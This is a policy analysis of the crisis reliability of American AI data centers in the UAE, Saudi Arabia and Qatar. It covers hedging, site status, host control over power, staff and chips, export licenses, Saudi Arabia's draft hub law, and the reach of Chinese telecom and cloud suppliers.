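# How far American AI data centers in the Gulf can be relied on in a crisis between Washington and Beijing

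## American AI data centers in the Gulf and what hedging means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar host, or want to host, data centers where American companies develop and run artificial intelligence. The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). All three states rely on the United States for military protection, but they also sell oil or gas to China and buy Chinese technology.

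Would a government that depends on Washington for security and on Beijing for much of its trade keep American AI chips running if the two powers clashed? Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that a war can reach these buildings, but they did not make any host choose between the United States and China. Answering the question requires an estimate of crisis reliability, which is the chance that hosted compute (chips and data centers that American companies use on another state's territory) stays running, secure and under its owner's control during a confrontation.

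### Hedging, alliance and neutrality

In finance, an investor hedges against a loss on one holding by buying another that gains when the first falls. Scholars of Southeast Asia applied the word to governments that would not pick a side between the United States and a rising China. In a 2005 study of the region, Evelyn Goh defined hedging as a set of strategies for states that cannot decide on a simpler course, such as balancing against a power (arming or allying against it), bandwagoning (lining up behind it) or neutrality. These states take a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other.

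Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers so as not to depend wholly on either. Kuik Cheng-Chwee gave a more exact account in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of Malaysia and Singapore. In Kuik's account, a hedging government pursues several policies whose effects counteract one another, because the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. Some of the policies benefit the country if relations with the rising power go well, and others limit the damage if relations go badly. Jean-Loup Samaan applied the idea to the Gulf in *Strategic Hedging in the Arabian Peninsula* (2018), which treats the monarchies' new ties with Asian powers as insurance against a smaller American role.

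Darren Lim and Zack Cooper objected in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that this definition is too broad. Nearly every country trades with China, and trade alone does not harm a state's relations with Washington. They would reserve the term for conduct that leaves doubt about whose side a state would take on security. By their test, Saudi Arabia is not hedging when it sells oil to China, but it might be if it bought Chinese missiles or hosted a Chinese military facility. Whichever definition an assessor uses, some ties to China are much better evidence than others of what a host would do under pressure.

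A hedging state avoids promising in advance what it will do if war comes, or words the promise loosely, whereas an ally commits itself. AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* (2025) reports that Washington named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, but despite its name, that status eases arms sales without obliging either country to fight for the other. Hedging also differs from neutrality, because a neutral state promises to help neither side, and governments that host American forces have not made that promise.

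Playing two sides for gain is hard to tell from hedging because the visible acts can be identical. A hedger keeps ties to both rivals as insurance and will accept losses to do so, while an opportunist wants each rival to offer more. One rough test is how a host reacts when a tie puts it at a disadvantage. A host that drops a Chinese partner as soon as Washington makes a better offer was probably using the partner as a bargaining chip, while one that keeps the partner and accepts a penalty probably values the tie as insurance.

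Hedging means putting off a choice between Washington and Beijing, so years of good service from the data centers in calm times are weak evidence of how a Gulf state would act in a crisis in which one of the two demands that it choose.

### Takeoff and the location of compute

Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities grow much faster than before. Models take over part of the work of designing and testing better models, the better models take over more of it, and each round takes less time than the last. If progress became, for illustration, ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a thirty-month lead at the ordinary pace. A lead of a few months could therefore decide the outcome of an AI confrontation, meaning a US-China crisis during a takeoff.

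This loop needs chips both to run the automated researchers, which are copies of a model, and to run the experiments they devise. A company that lost a tenth of its chips would therefore have fewer researchers and less capacity for experiments. It also could not replace the chips quickly, and the contest might be over before it did. Land clearing for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi began in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, and the buildings were complete about eighteen months later.

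Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) has the same emphasis. Intelligence services have long targeted telecommunications and data sites abroad, but a single facility now holds more value, and its loss could become a strategic disadvantage faster. Brookings adds that a host may gain leverage over American decisions in a crisis, and that the cost of relocation would make this hard to undo. The danger depends on what a site is used for, however. A data center used to answer customers' questions in Riyadh matters less to a research race than one used to train the next model or run experiments for it.

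The United States has several reasons to take the risk. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) argues that Gulf capacity would multiply America's own, provided it stays aligned with American firms. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a mutual dependence, since American firms want Gulf energy and capital while the Gulf states need American technology. Building at home has also become harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay a fifth of planned projects worldwide.

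The value of a Gulf site depends largely on whether it adds to American compute or only moves it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on European AI policy, argues that chip factories already run close to their limit, so new data centers in one region do not raise the world total. If that is right, most chips installed in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to American sites, such as those in Texas, and the United States takes on the risk of relying on a host country for little extra capacity. If American sites lack power and the chips would otherwise sit in storage, the Gulf sites are worth much more. Chip supply and power are both real constraints, and which one limits American compute can change from year to year.

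### What stands in the Gulf in late 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against Gulf sites in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, when American companies were discussing very large clusters with Middle Eastern autocracies. He warned that the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could leak to China, that a ruler could seize the machines once the AI race intensified, and that even an unspoken threat to do so would give a dictator leverage over the technology. Among that year's deals, the newsletter Transformer listed a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and a $5.3 billion Amazon commitment in Saudi Arabia. Plans have since grown by orders of magnitude, but working capacity has not kept up.

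G42 leads the five-gigawatt campus, which the UAE has been redesigning since the Iranian attacks. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) to go live in 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, said in December 2025 that this phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

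*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026, that two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete, but it does not establish that chips are running there. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on November 18, gave its current power as zero and projected 200 MW for December, but the newest detailed satellite image behind it was a year old. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) gives G42's timetable for the full gigawatt as three years from October 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028.

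Ownership complicates the idea of reliability. G42 pays for the buildings at Stargate UAE while OpenAI and Oracle operate the site, according to ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At Stargate UAE, "under its owner's control" may therefore mean under the control of a senior member of the host government. Washington's concern there is whether OpenAI, as user and joint operator, keeps its access. An Amazon data center poses a simpler problem because an American company both owns and runs it. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compares four Emirati and Saudi deals and finds that American operational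 control varies significantly among them.

Saudi Arabia's main builder is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*, and talks of more than six in the longer run. Construction is still at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that work has started on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes a second site that had only reached the tender stage in October.

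Humain's borrowing is a better guide to its scale than its targets. Two loans signed on November 8, 2026 cover chips for about 25 MW and grid connections for up to one gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain also plans 84 MW of computing with Nvidia, including 50 MW for a US customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Amazon's Saudi cloud region, with three separate zones, was due to open in December 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

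Qatar started later and on a smaller scale. In December 2025, Qai, an AI company under the Qatari sovereign wealth fund, and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for projects in Qatar and abroad. Europe 2031's list of gigawatt-scale announcements has one for the UAE, three for Saudi Arabia and none for Qatar.

| Host | Site or plan | Owner, operator and American user | Announced | Latest position | Source |
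|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | UAE-US AI Campus | G42 leads | 5,000 MW | Redesign under way, September 2026 | The Straits Times |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, within the campus | Chips probably G42's; OpenAI and Oracle operate; OpenAI uses | 1,000 MW | Buildings for 200 MW complete, December 2026 | Epoch AI; Nagraj |
| UAE | Ajman | Khazna builds | 100 MW | Due December 2026, over a year late | Epoch AI |
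| Saudi Arabia | Oxagon | Humain and DataVolt build | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction, September 2026 | MEED |
| Saudi Arabia | Al-Saad, Riyadh | Humain | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | Out to tender, October 2026 | MEED |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia expansion | Humain; unnamed US customer for 50 MW | 84 MW | Plan announced October 2026 | The National |
| Saudi Arabia | Amazon cloud region | Amazon | $5.3 billion | Due December 2026 | ServerNews |
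| Qatar | Qai and Brookfield venture | Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion | Announced December 2025 | Companies' announcement |

Adding up the rows would count some items twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the campus and the chips Humain ordered may go into buildings listed elsewhere in the table.

The data centers also need chips, and to get them the hosts need an export license, which is American permission to ship controlled goods abroad. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. It attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute urged it to publish. The memo estimates that a gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips, so each company's 35,000 would draw about 70 MW. Humain's later order implies more power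 per chip. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports about 27,000 processors for 84 MW, and at that ratio 35,000 would draw roughly 110 MW.

Either way, G42's allowance would fill only a third to a little over half of the two finished buildings. It was also far below what the parties had discussed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described a UAE quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth, and Humain spoke of 600,000 units over three years. The approvals predate the American export rule of July 2026, so they show how much was licensed at first, not the most that could be.

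Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The Gulf's share can only be calculated roughly. Epoch AI rates the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, housed in two buildings, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. The world had more than 15 million of these in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the two buildings would hold at most 1.7 percent of that stock once they are full. That equals about 2.4 percent of the compute owned by the five largest American cloud companies, which held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Both percentages are too high for December 2026, because the stock has grown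 since.

The announced plans would not make the United States as a whole much more exposed. If the UAE built all five gigawatts and Humain all six by 2031, they would have about 3 percent of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for that year. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised safeguards to keep the two states from overtaking the United States in compute, but neither would come close on these numbers. Individual companies could be more exposed. AGSI counts 20 gigawatts in OpenAI's announced plans with the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom. Stargate UAE at full size would equal a twentieth of that, all on one site and with chips that probably belong to G42.

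## What a host could do to a data center and what could prevent it

A government can stop a data center on its territory within minutes, because the site depends on electricity and cables from outside. It would find it much harder to use the chips afterwards or read the models stored on them. Most current protections guard against Chinese theft or smuggling and do little to keep the power on.

### Acts that would count as failure

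A host has milder options than sending soldiers. Customs officers can hold a shipment of chips for inspection, or a ministry can delay a building permit, and the company may not know for months whether it faces pressure or ordinary bureaucracy. The host can also set conditions, such as barring American military work at the site. The table lists acts from mild to severe, with rough estimates of how quickly each could take effect at a site that is already running.

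| Act | How fast it works | Would the American company notice? | Can the host undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying permits or chip imports | Weeks to months | Yes, but not whether it is deliberate | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Setting conditions on use | Days to months | Yes | Yes, by a new agreement |
| Cutting power or network links | Seconds to minutes | At once, though the cause may be unclear | Usually within hours or days |
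| Demanding access to data or weights | Hours to weeks | Not if the order goes secretly to local staff | No, once someone has copied them |
| Admitting a rival's users | Hours to days | Only with independent monitoring | Partly: access can end, but the users keep what they made |
| Seizing the site | Hours | At once | Yes, but equipment may come back damaged |

A host that copied a model's weights and passed them to China could not take them back, whereas a power cut ends when the power is restored. Copying is also harder to notice than a power cut, because every server can keep working normally while it happens.

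### Who controls each layer

American companies use Gulf compute under three arrangements. They own and operate some sites, as Amazon does, and are tenants at host-owned sites such as Stargate UAE. They can also rent capacity at sites that Humain and G42 build, own and run. The table shows who would normally control each layer, although contracts can change the details.

| Layer | American-owned and operated | Host-owned, American tenant | Host-owned and operated |
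|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Host state, through leases and permits | Host company and state | Host company and state |
| Power | State utility; owner runs backup generators | State utility; host company or tenant runs backup | State utility and host company |
| Cooling | Owner, with local power and water | Host company builds it; operator runs it | Host company |
| Cables | Local carriers outside the fence, owner inside | Local carriers outside, operator inside | Local carriers and host company |
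| Staff | Owner hires; state issues visas | Both companies hire; state issues visas | Host company |
| Chips | Owner | Host company owns them; tenant uses them | Host company |
| Encryption keys | Owner, who can keep them abroad | Tenant, if contract and design allow | Host company, unless customers keep their own |
| Weights | Owner | Tenant | Host company, or the customers who upload them |

American ownership makes little difference in the first four rows. Backup generators help only while their fuel lasts, and the trucks that refill them use roads that the host's police control. If the host cut the site's cables, a satellite link could still carry commands, but it would carry far too little data to serve customers. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the UAE will replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites in response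 to Iran's attacks. Dispersal limits what one missile can destroy, but the new sites would presumably still rely on Emirati utilities and carriers.

The size of a site affects how easily its host could disguise a power cut. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. By that ratio, a 200 MW site uses about 1 percent, so few people would believe that a national shortage had forced the government to disconnect it. If the campus reaches its full five gigawatts, a hot summer would be a plausible reason to ration its power, and an American tenant would struggle to tell a real shortage from a pretext.

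The arrangements differ most in who employs the staff and who owns and operates the chips. An American owner chooses who enters the server halls and can keep secrets from its landlord. If a company from the host country employs the engineers, the host government can give orders to people who already have access. If that company also owns and operates the chips, the government has no need to seize them, because the company can reassign them to another customer.

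### Why seized chips are hard to use

Suppose police take over a site that an American company owns and runs. If the company's staff shut down the servers first, the chips' working memory empties and the model's weights remain only in encrypted storage, so the police would have the hardware without a usable copy of the model.

To run its own work on an American data center, the host would have to replace the owner's passwords and control software, set up the network that joins tens of thousands of chips, and operate the cooling. This is possible because the chips are general-purpose and much of the software that runs on them is publicly available. A company such as G42, which already operates AI clusters, might get a useful part of the site working in weeks, while a ministry without engineers experienced in this work could take many months.

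Spare parts would then become a problem. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 a day. American suppliers would presumably stop selling replacements, but the host could strip parts from some servers to repair others and keep a shrinking cluster running for months. A ban on spare parts might therefore have little effect in a short confrontation.

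A host that wants leverage over Washington has little reason to try to use the chips itself. It can deny the United States the whole site on the first day, but it would start using the chips later and at a smaller scale.

### Technical protections

Encryption protects the weights best when the servers are off. The stored data is unreadable without a key, which is a secret number. If an American company keeps its keys in the United States and sends them to the site only when the servers start, a thief who takes the drives cannot read the weights. The company can also stop its software from restarting under someone else's control by refusing to send the keys again. But this arrangement also lets the host prevent a restart by blocking the cables that carry the keys.

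Models are more exposed while running, because chips must decrypt the weights to compute with them. Recent processors offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and lets a remote owner check that the hardware and software are genuine. In October 2025, the academic study *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines. An attacker could then undermine the matching protection on Nvidia chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host can get.

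Location checks can detect smuggling. A chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip through optical fiber takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. The check would therefore expose a chip that had been moved from Abu Dhabi to China, but a chip that the host had seized and left in its rack would still pass. Senator Tom Cotton proposed in 2025 that exported chips carry such checks. A remote off switch would be more effective against seizure, but Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have none, and a host would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could turn off.

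G42's own security rules also concentrate on China. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company screens customers, workers and visitors, bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centers, and uses only Western hardware. The company encrypts the computing systems to an American government standard and keeps them physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an attacker who breaks into a camera cannot reach the servers. These measures make theft by an outsider harder, but they do not stop the operator from turning off the cooling, which would force the chips to shut down within minutes.

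The monitoring has a similar weakness. G42 records activity throughout its sites and can spot changes in computing load that suggest a customer is building a very large model. The monitoring is meant to reveal dangerous uses, but G42, which is under the national security adviser's control, could also use it to learn when an American tenant is in the middle of an important training run.

According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, which tracks each workload cryptographically and shows American partners in real time who is using the chips. If it works as the embassy describes, it would be the most useful safeguard against a host that secretly gave Chinese users access. But Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called it "a voluntary framework", and G42 could stop the feed. That would alert Washington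 to a problem but leave it unable to see what the problem was.

### Licenses and promises between governments

Export licenses give the United States leverage over chips that have not yet been delivered. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, stopped requiring individual chip licenses for several groups of buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Chips for anyone else in the country still need a license.

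The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then the two firms are supposed to "become U.S. companies" or apply again, but the rule does not define that phrase, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The deadline gives Washington a regular occasion to ask for better safeguards, but less leverage over chips already in the country. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived.

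The rule also does not fully guard against seizure. It covers transfers within the UAE as well as exports, so G42 would need a license to pass its chips to an unapproved Emirati firm. But government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, are approved recipients, so one of them could apparently take over G42's chips without a chip license. Morgan Lewis stresses that restrictions on particular end uses and users still apply to all approved recipients. Those restrictions could make some later uses of the chips illegal under American law, but they would not restore an American tenant's access.

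No common standard covers all three hosts. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for chip exports worldwide. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm expects the UAE rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states. The security conditions on the first approvals for G42 and Humain would be a natural starting point for a common standard if Washington published them.

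Agreements between the governments are broader and vaguer. The UAE Embassy lists three: the AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025; the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains, which the UAE signed in January 2026; and an assurance agreement that accompanied Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024. It describes the last as binding on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. A host could meet all four standards and still disconnect the site. The embassy also quotes Al Otaiba as saying "We are not hedging", but that describes present policy and does not commit the UAE to anything in a future crisis.

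### Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign-governed data centers

Saudi Arabia proposed a more specific legal promise in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let data centers in the kingdom operate under foreign law. The idea resembles an embassy for data, and Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces it to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep government data in Luxembourg under Estonian control.

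The draft sets out three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data center or a separate part of one:

- A private hub serves a foreign government alone and operates under that government's law. Saudi officials could enter only in emergencies such as a fire, and the kingdom would pledge to safeguard connectivity and resources, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*.
- An extended hub lets a private operator host data under a foreign country's law, if that country makes an agreement with Saudi Arabia and vouches for the operator. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording unclear on whether the operator would receive similar immunities.
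- A virtual hub belongs to a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia. Courts in the customer's home country would have jurisdiction over the customer's content, but the hub would get no diplomatic-style privileges.

The strongest protection therefore goes to governments, while an American AI company would normally need an extended or virtual hub. The virtual hub has a further weakness in a dispute with China, because Saudi authorities could act against content if they reasonably consider hosting it a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. If Beijing complained that Americans were using a model in Riyadh to attack Chinese networks, the Saudi government would have a legal reason to intervene.

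The Council of Ministers could also end any hub agreement to protect national security or sovereignty. The law firm Pinsent Masons says a transition of 120 days or longer would follow, while Reed Smith, another law firm, describes an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. Four months is ample time to copy data abroad but, judging by the pace of construction at Stargate UAE, far too short to build a replacement site.

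The draft appears not to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide, says the kingdom has not enacted it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists nine new Saudi policies, guidelines and consultations on AI and data as of July 2026, and the hub law is not among them, though this is only indirect evidence. An assessor should give the draft no weight as a protection until the official gazette publishes it, and it would take effect only sixty days after that.

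### A power cut during a training run

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is 30 days into a 90-day training run at a 200 MW site when the host disconnects the site from the grid. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, the site holds about 100,000 chips. The developer saves a checkpoint, a complete record of the training so far, every half hour and copies one to the United States every six hours. Backup generators power the storage and network equipment but not the chips. These figures are assumptions.

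One minute after the host cuts the power, the chips are off and the work since the last checkpoint is lost. That is fifteen minutes of computing on average, or 25,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). The developer has received alarms but cannot yet tell whether the host ordered the shutdown or equipment failed. Even if the power returned immediately, engineers might need several hours to restart the cooling, test the servers and replace failed parts. If the host has also cut the cables, the newest checkpoint the developer can reach is the one in the United States, which is up to six hours old.

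After a day of downtime, the site has lost 2.4 million chip-hours, a little over 1 percent of the planned run. By then the developer must decide whether to wait or move the run elsewhere. Finding 100,000 free chips is much harder than moving the data. A common training method stores about 14 bytes for each weight, so a model with two trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 28 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in under 40 minutes.

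After one month, a developer that waited has lost 72 million chip-hours and will finish at least a month late. One that moved the run early may be only days behind, but it had to take chips from customers or other research, which lost the computing time instead. A developer that had kept every checkpoint on the site could fare worse than either. With the cables cut, it could not reach the first 30 days of training, another 72 million chip-hours of work, and would have to start again or bargain with the host for the drives.

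## Chinese technology in Gulf networks, clouds and AI

Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker that the United States put on an export blacklist in 2019, supplies phone networks in all three host states. Chinese companies also sell cloud services from data centers in Riyadh and Dubai. But there is no public evidence that the large AI sites built for American companies contain Chinese chips. An assessor should examine networks, clouds and AI chips separately, because a host can depend on China for its phone network and on the United States for its AI chips.

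For each layer, the map should record the supplier, its local partner, whether the system is running, and how long the host would take to replace it. Press releases are a poor guide to what is running, because many announce a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. The table shows the situation in late 2026 as far as public evidence establishes it.

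| Layer | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Huawei at both operators, e& and du; US firm Mavenir also at e& | Huawei at Zain KSA; Ericsson at stc | Huawei chosen for Ooredoo's core network |
| Cloud | Alibaba Cloud, with two data centers in Dubai | Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud operating; Tencent Cloud licensed; BytePlus building with Mobily | Oracle for government; Huawei has an MoU with MEEZA |
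| Smart cities and surveillance | No current Chinese supplier confirmed | Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo agreements; SenseTime venture of unclear status | No current Chinese supplier confirmed |
| AI chips | No Chinese deployment known | Talks with Intellifusion; no deployment known | No Chinese deployment known |
| Open AI models | Alibaba's Qwen at a bank and other firms | Humain model built on MiniMax-M3 | No Chinese model confirmed |

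### Phone networks

A Chinese supplier matters most in a network's core, the central computers that identify each user and route traffic. Base stations are easier to replace because an operator can change them one town at a time.

In the UAE, e& is adding Huawei software to its network core to collect and analyze data in real time, predict faults and allocate capacity, according to Zawya's *e& brings AI to the heart of 5G-Advanced with Huawei*. The other Emirati operator, du, signed a three-year agreement with Huawei for equipment and joint development in December 2025, according to Huawei's *du first global integration of 25Gbps E-band Backhaul into 5G-A* (2025). But e& also has a long-term deal for core software with Mavenir, an American company, according to AAP's *Mavenir and e& UAE Announce Multi-Year Strategic Technology Partnership at #MWC25* (2025).

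Saudi operators also use both Chinese and Western suppliers. Zain KSA worked with Huawei on software that improves its 5G coverage, according to GSMA's *Zain KSA deploys 600MHz NR network* (2026). In April 2026, Zain KSA's digital brand Yaqoot chose Huawei to upgrade its business systems. The larger operator stc, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund controls, extended its 5G contract with Sweden's Ericsson in September, according to GDN Online's *Stc, Ericsson expand 5G partnership in Saudi Arabia* (2026). None of these announcements gives Huawei's share of the national network.

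Ooredoo, Qatar's state-controlled main operator, appears to rely on Huawei most heavily. In March 2024 it committed to modernizing all its core networks with Huawei, including the one in Qatar, according to Qatar News Agency's *Ooredoo Partners with Huawei to Prepare Core Networks to Transition to 5.5G* (2024).

### Clouds and smart cities

Saudi Arabia has the widest range of Chinese clouds. Huawei opened a cloud region with three separate zones in Riyadh in September 2023, after announcing a plan to invest $400 million over five years, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech giant Huawei opens a cloud data center in Saudi Arabia* (2023). The three main Saudi phone operators were to connect to it, and Huawei said it would support government services, as Mobile Europe's *New cloud data centre in Riyadh will serve the Middle East* reports. Huawei was still expanding the business in May 2026,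 when it appointed a Saudi distributor.

Other Chinese firms have followed. Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud, which has invested $150 million in the kingdom, obtained a license to serve government and finance clients. BytePlus, the cloud arm of TikTok's founder ByteDance, is building in Riyadh with the operator Mobily. Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT) puts the two companies' joint investment at more than $150 million. The ministry also lists Alibaba Cloud as a provider operating in the kingdom.

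The announced Huawei, Tencent and BytePlus investments add up to about $700 million, roughly an eighth of what Amazon alone plans to spend on its Saudi cloud. But spending is an imperfect measure of dependence. Nagraj (2025), in *Tencent expects Middle East gaming and super-apps boom*, describes a business built largely on games and apps, which a government could tolerate losing. A much smaller contract could create more dependence if ministries or banks used Tencent's servers to run essential systems.

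In the UAE, Alibaba Cloud has operated from Dubai since 2016 and opened a second data center in October 2025. Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025) lists private companies as new customers, including Wio Bank, which plans to run AI banking assistants on Alibaba's local servers. In Qatar, Huawei signed memorandums of understanding with MEEZA, an IT services company, in late 2025, covering private digital infrastructure, AI services and training. The Qatari government's own cloud comes from Oracle, an American company. *MCIT and Oracle Sign Agreement to Expand Dedicated Cloud Regions* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, describes plans to expand it.

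Surveillance is the hardest layer to map, because security agencies seldom publish their contracts. In September 2022, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund announced it would invest $776 million in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial-recognition software, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia, China Working Closely Together In Artificial Intelligence Life Management Applications*. It is unclear whether the venture still operates. Chang's *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows* reports that NHC, the Saudi housing ministry's property developer, has smart-city agreements with Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo. An assessor should find out whether such agreements lead to systems that Chinese engineers maintain, since a city could not easily do without them.

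### AI chips and open models

The Gulf has adopted Chinese phone equipment but not, on any known scale, Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend. In August 2026, Huawei offered to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government with 1,408 Ascend 950 chips and 600 more Ascend chips of the same or an older type. The deal would have been the first known export of Huawei's most advanced AI chips, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Washington responded with a rival offer.

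No Gulf state is known to have those chips, if Egypt would have been the first to get them. Older Ascend models could still be running in Huawei's Riyadh cloud. US law discourages larger purchases, since BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach export controls. Saudi Arabia has still shown interest, and its communications minister discussed chips for running AI models with the Chinese firm Intellifusion in 2026, according to the Saudi MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants, Visits KAUST Innovation Hub* (2026).

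Chinese AI models have spread more easily than the chips. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, modify and run them. In September 2026, Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to GDN Online, the model has 428 billion weights, and MiniMax trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. In the UAE, Wio Bank and the healthcare payments company Accumed are adopting Alibaba's Qwen. G42 and MBZUAI, a state university in Abu Dhabi, also built their 2025 reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen.

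### What Humain promised about Huawei

In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for permission to buy advanced American chips, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one that it would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Washington approved the chips the following month.

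The promise covers Humain, and nothing public suggests that it binds other Saudi state firms. Three weeks after Amin's interview, Caixin's *Saudi Arabia Rolls Out the Red Carpet for Chinese Tech Firms* (2025) reported that the kingdom was stepping up efforts to attract Chinese technology investment. The communications minister talked with Huawei about closer cooperation on AI and cloud computing during the 2026 tour that included Intellifusion. NHC's agreement with Huawei also suggests that state firms remain free to deal with the company, but Chang's report is undated, so the agreement may predate the promise.

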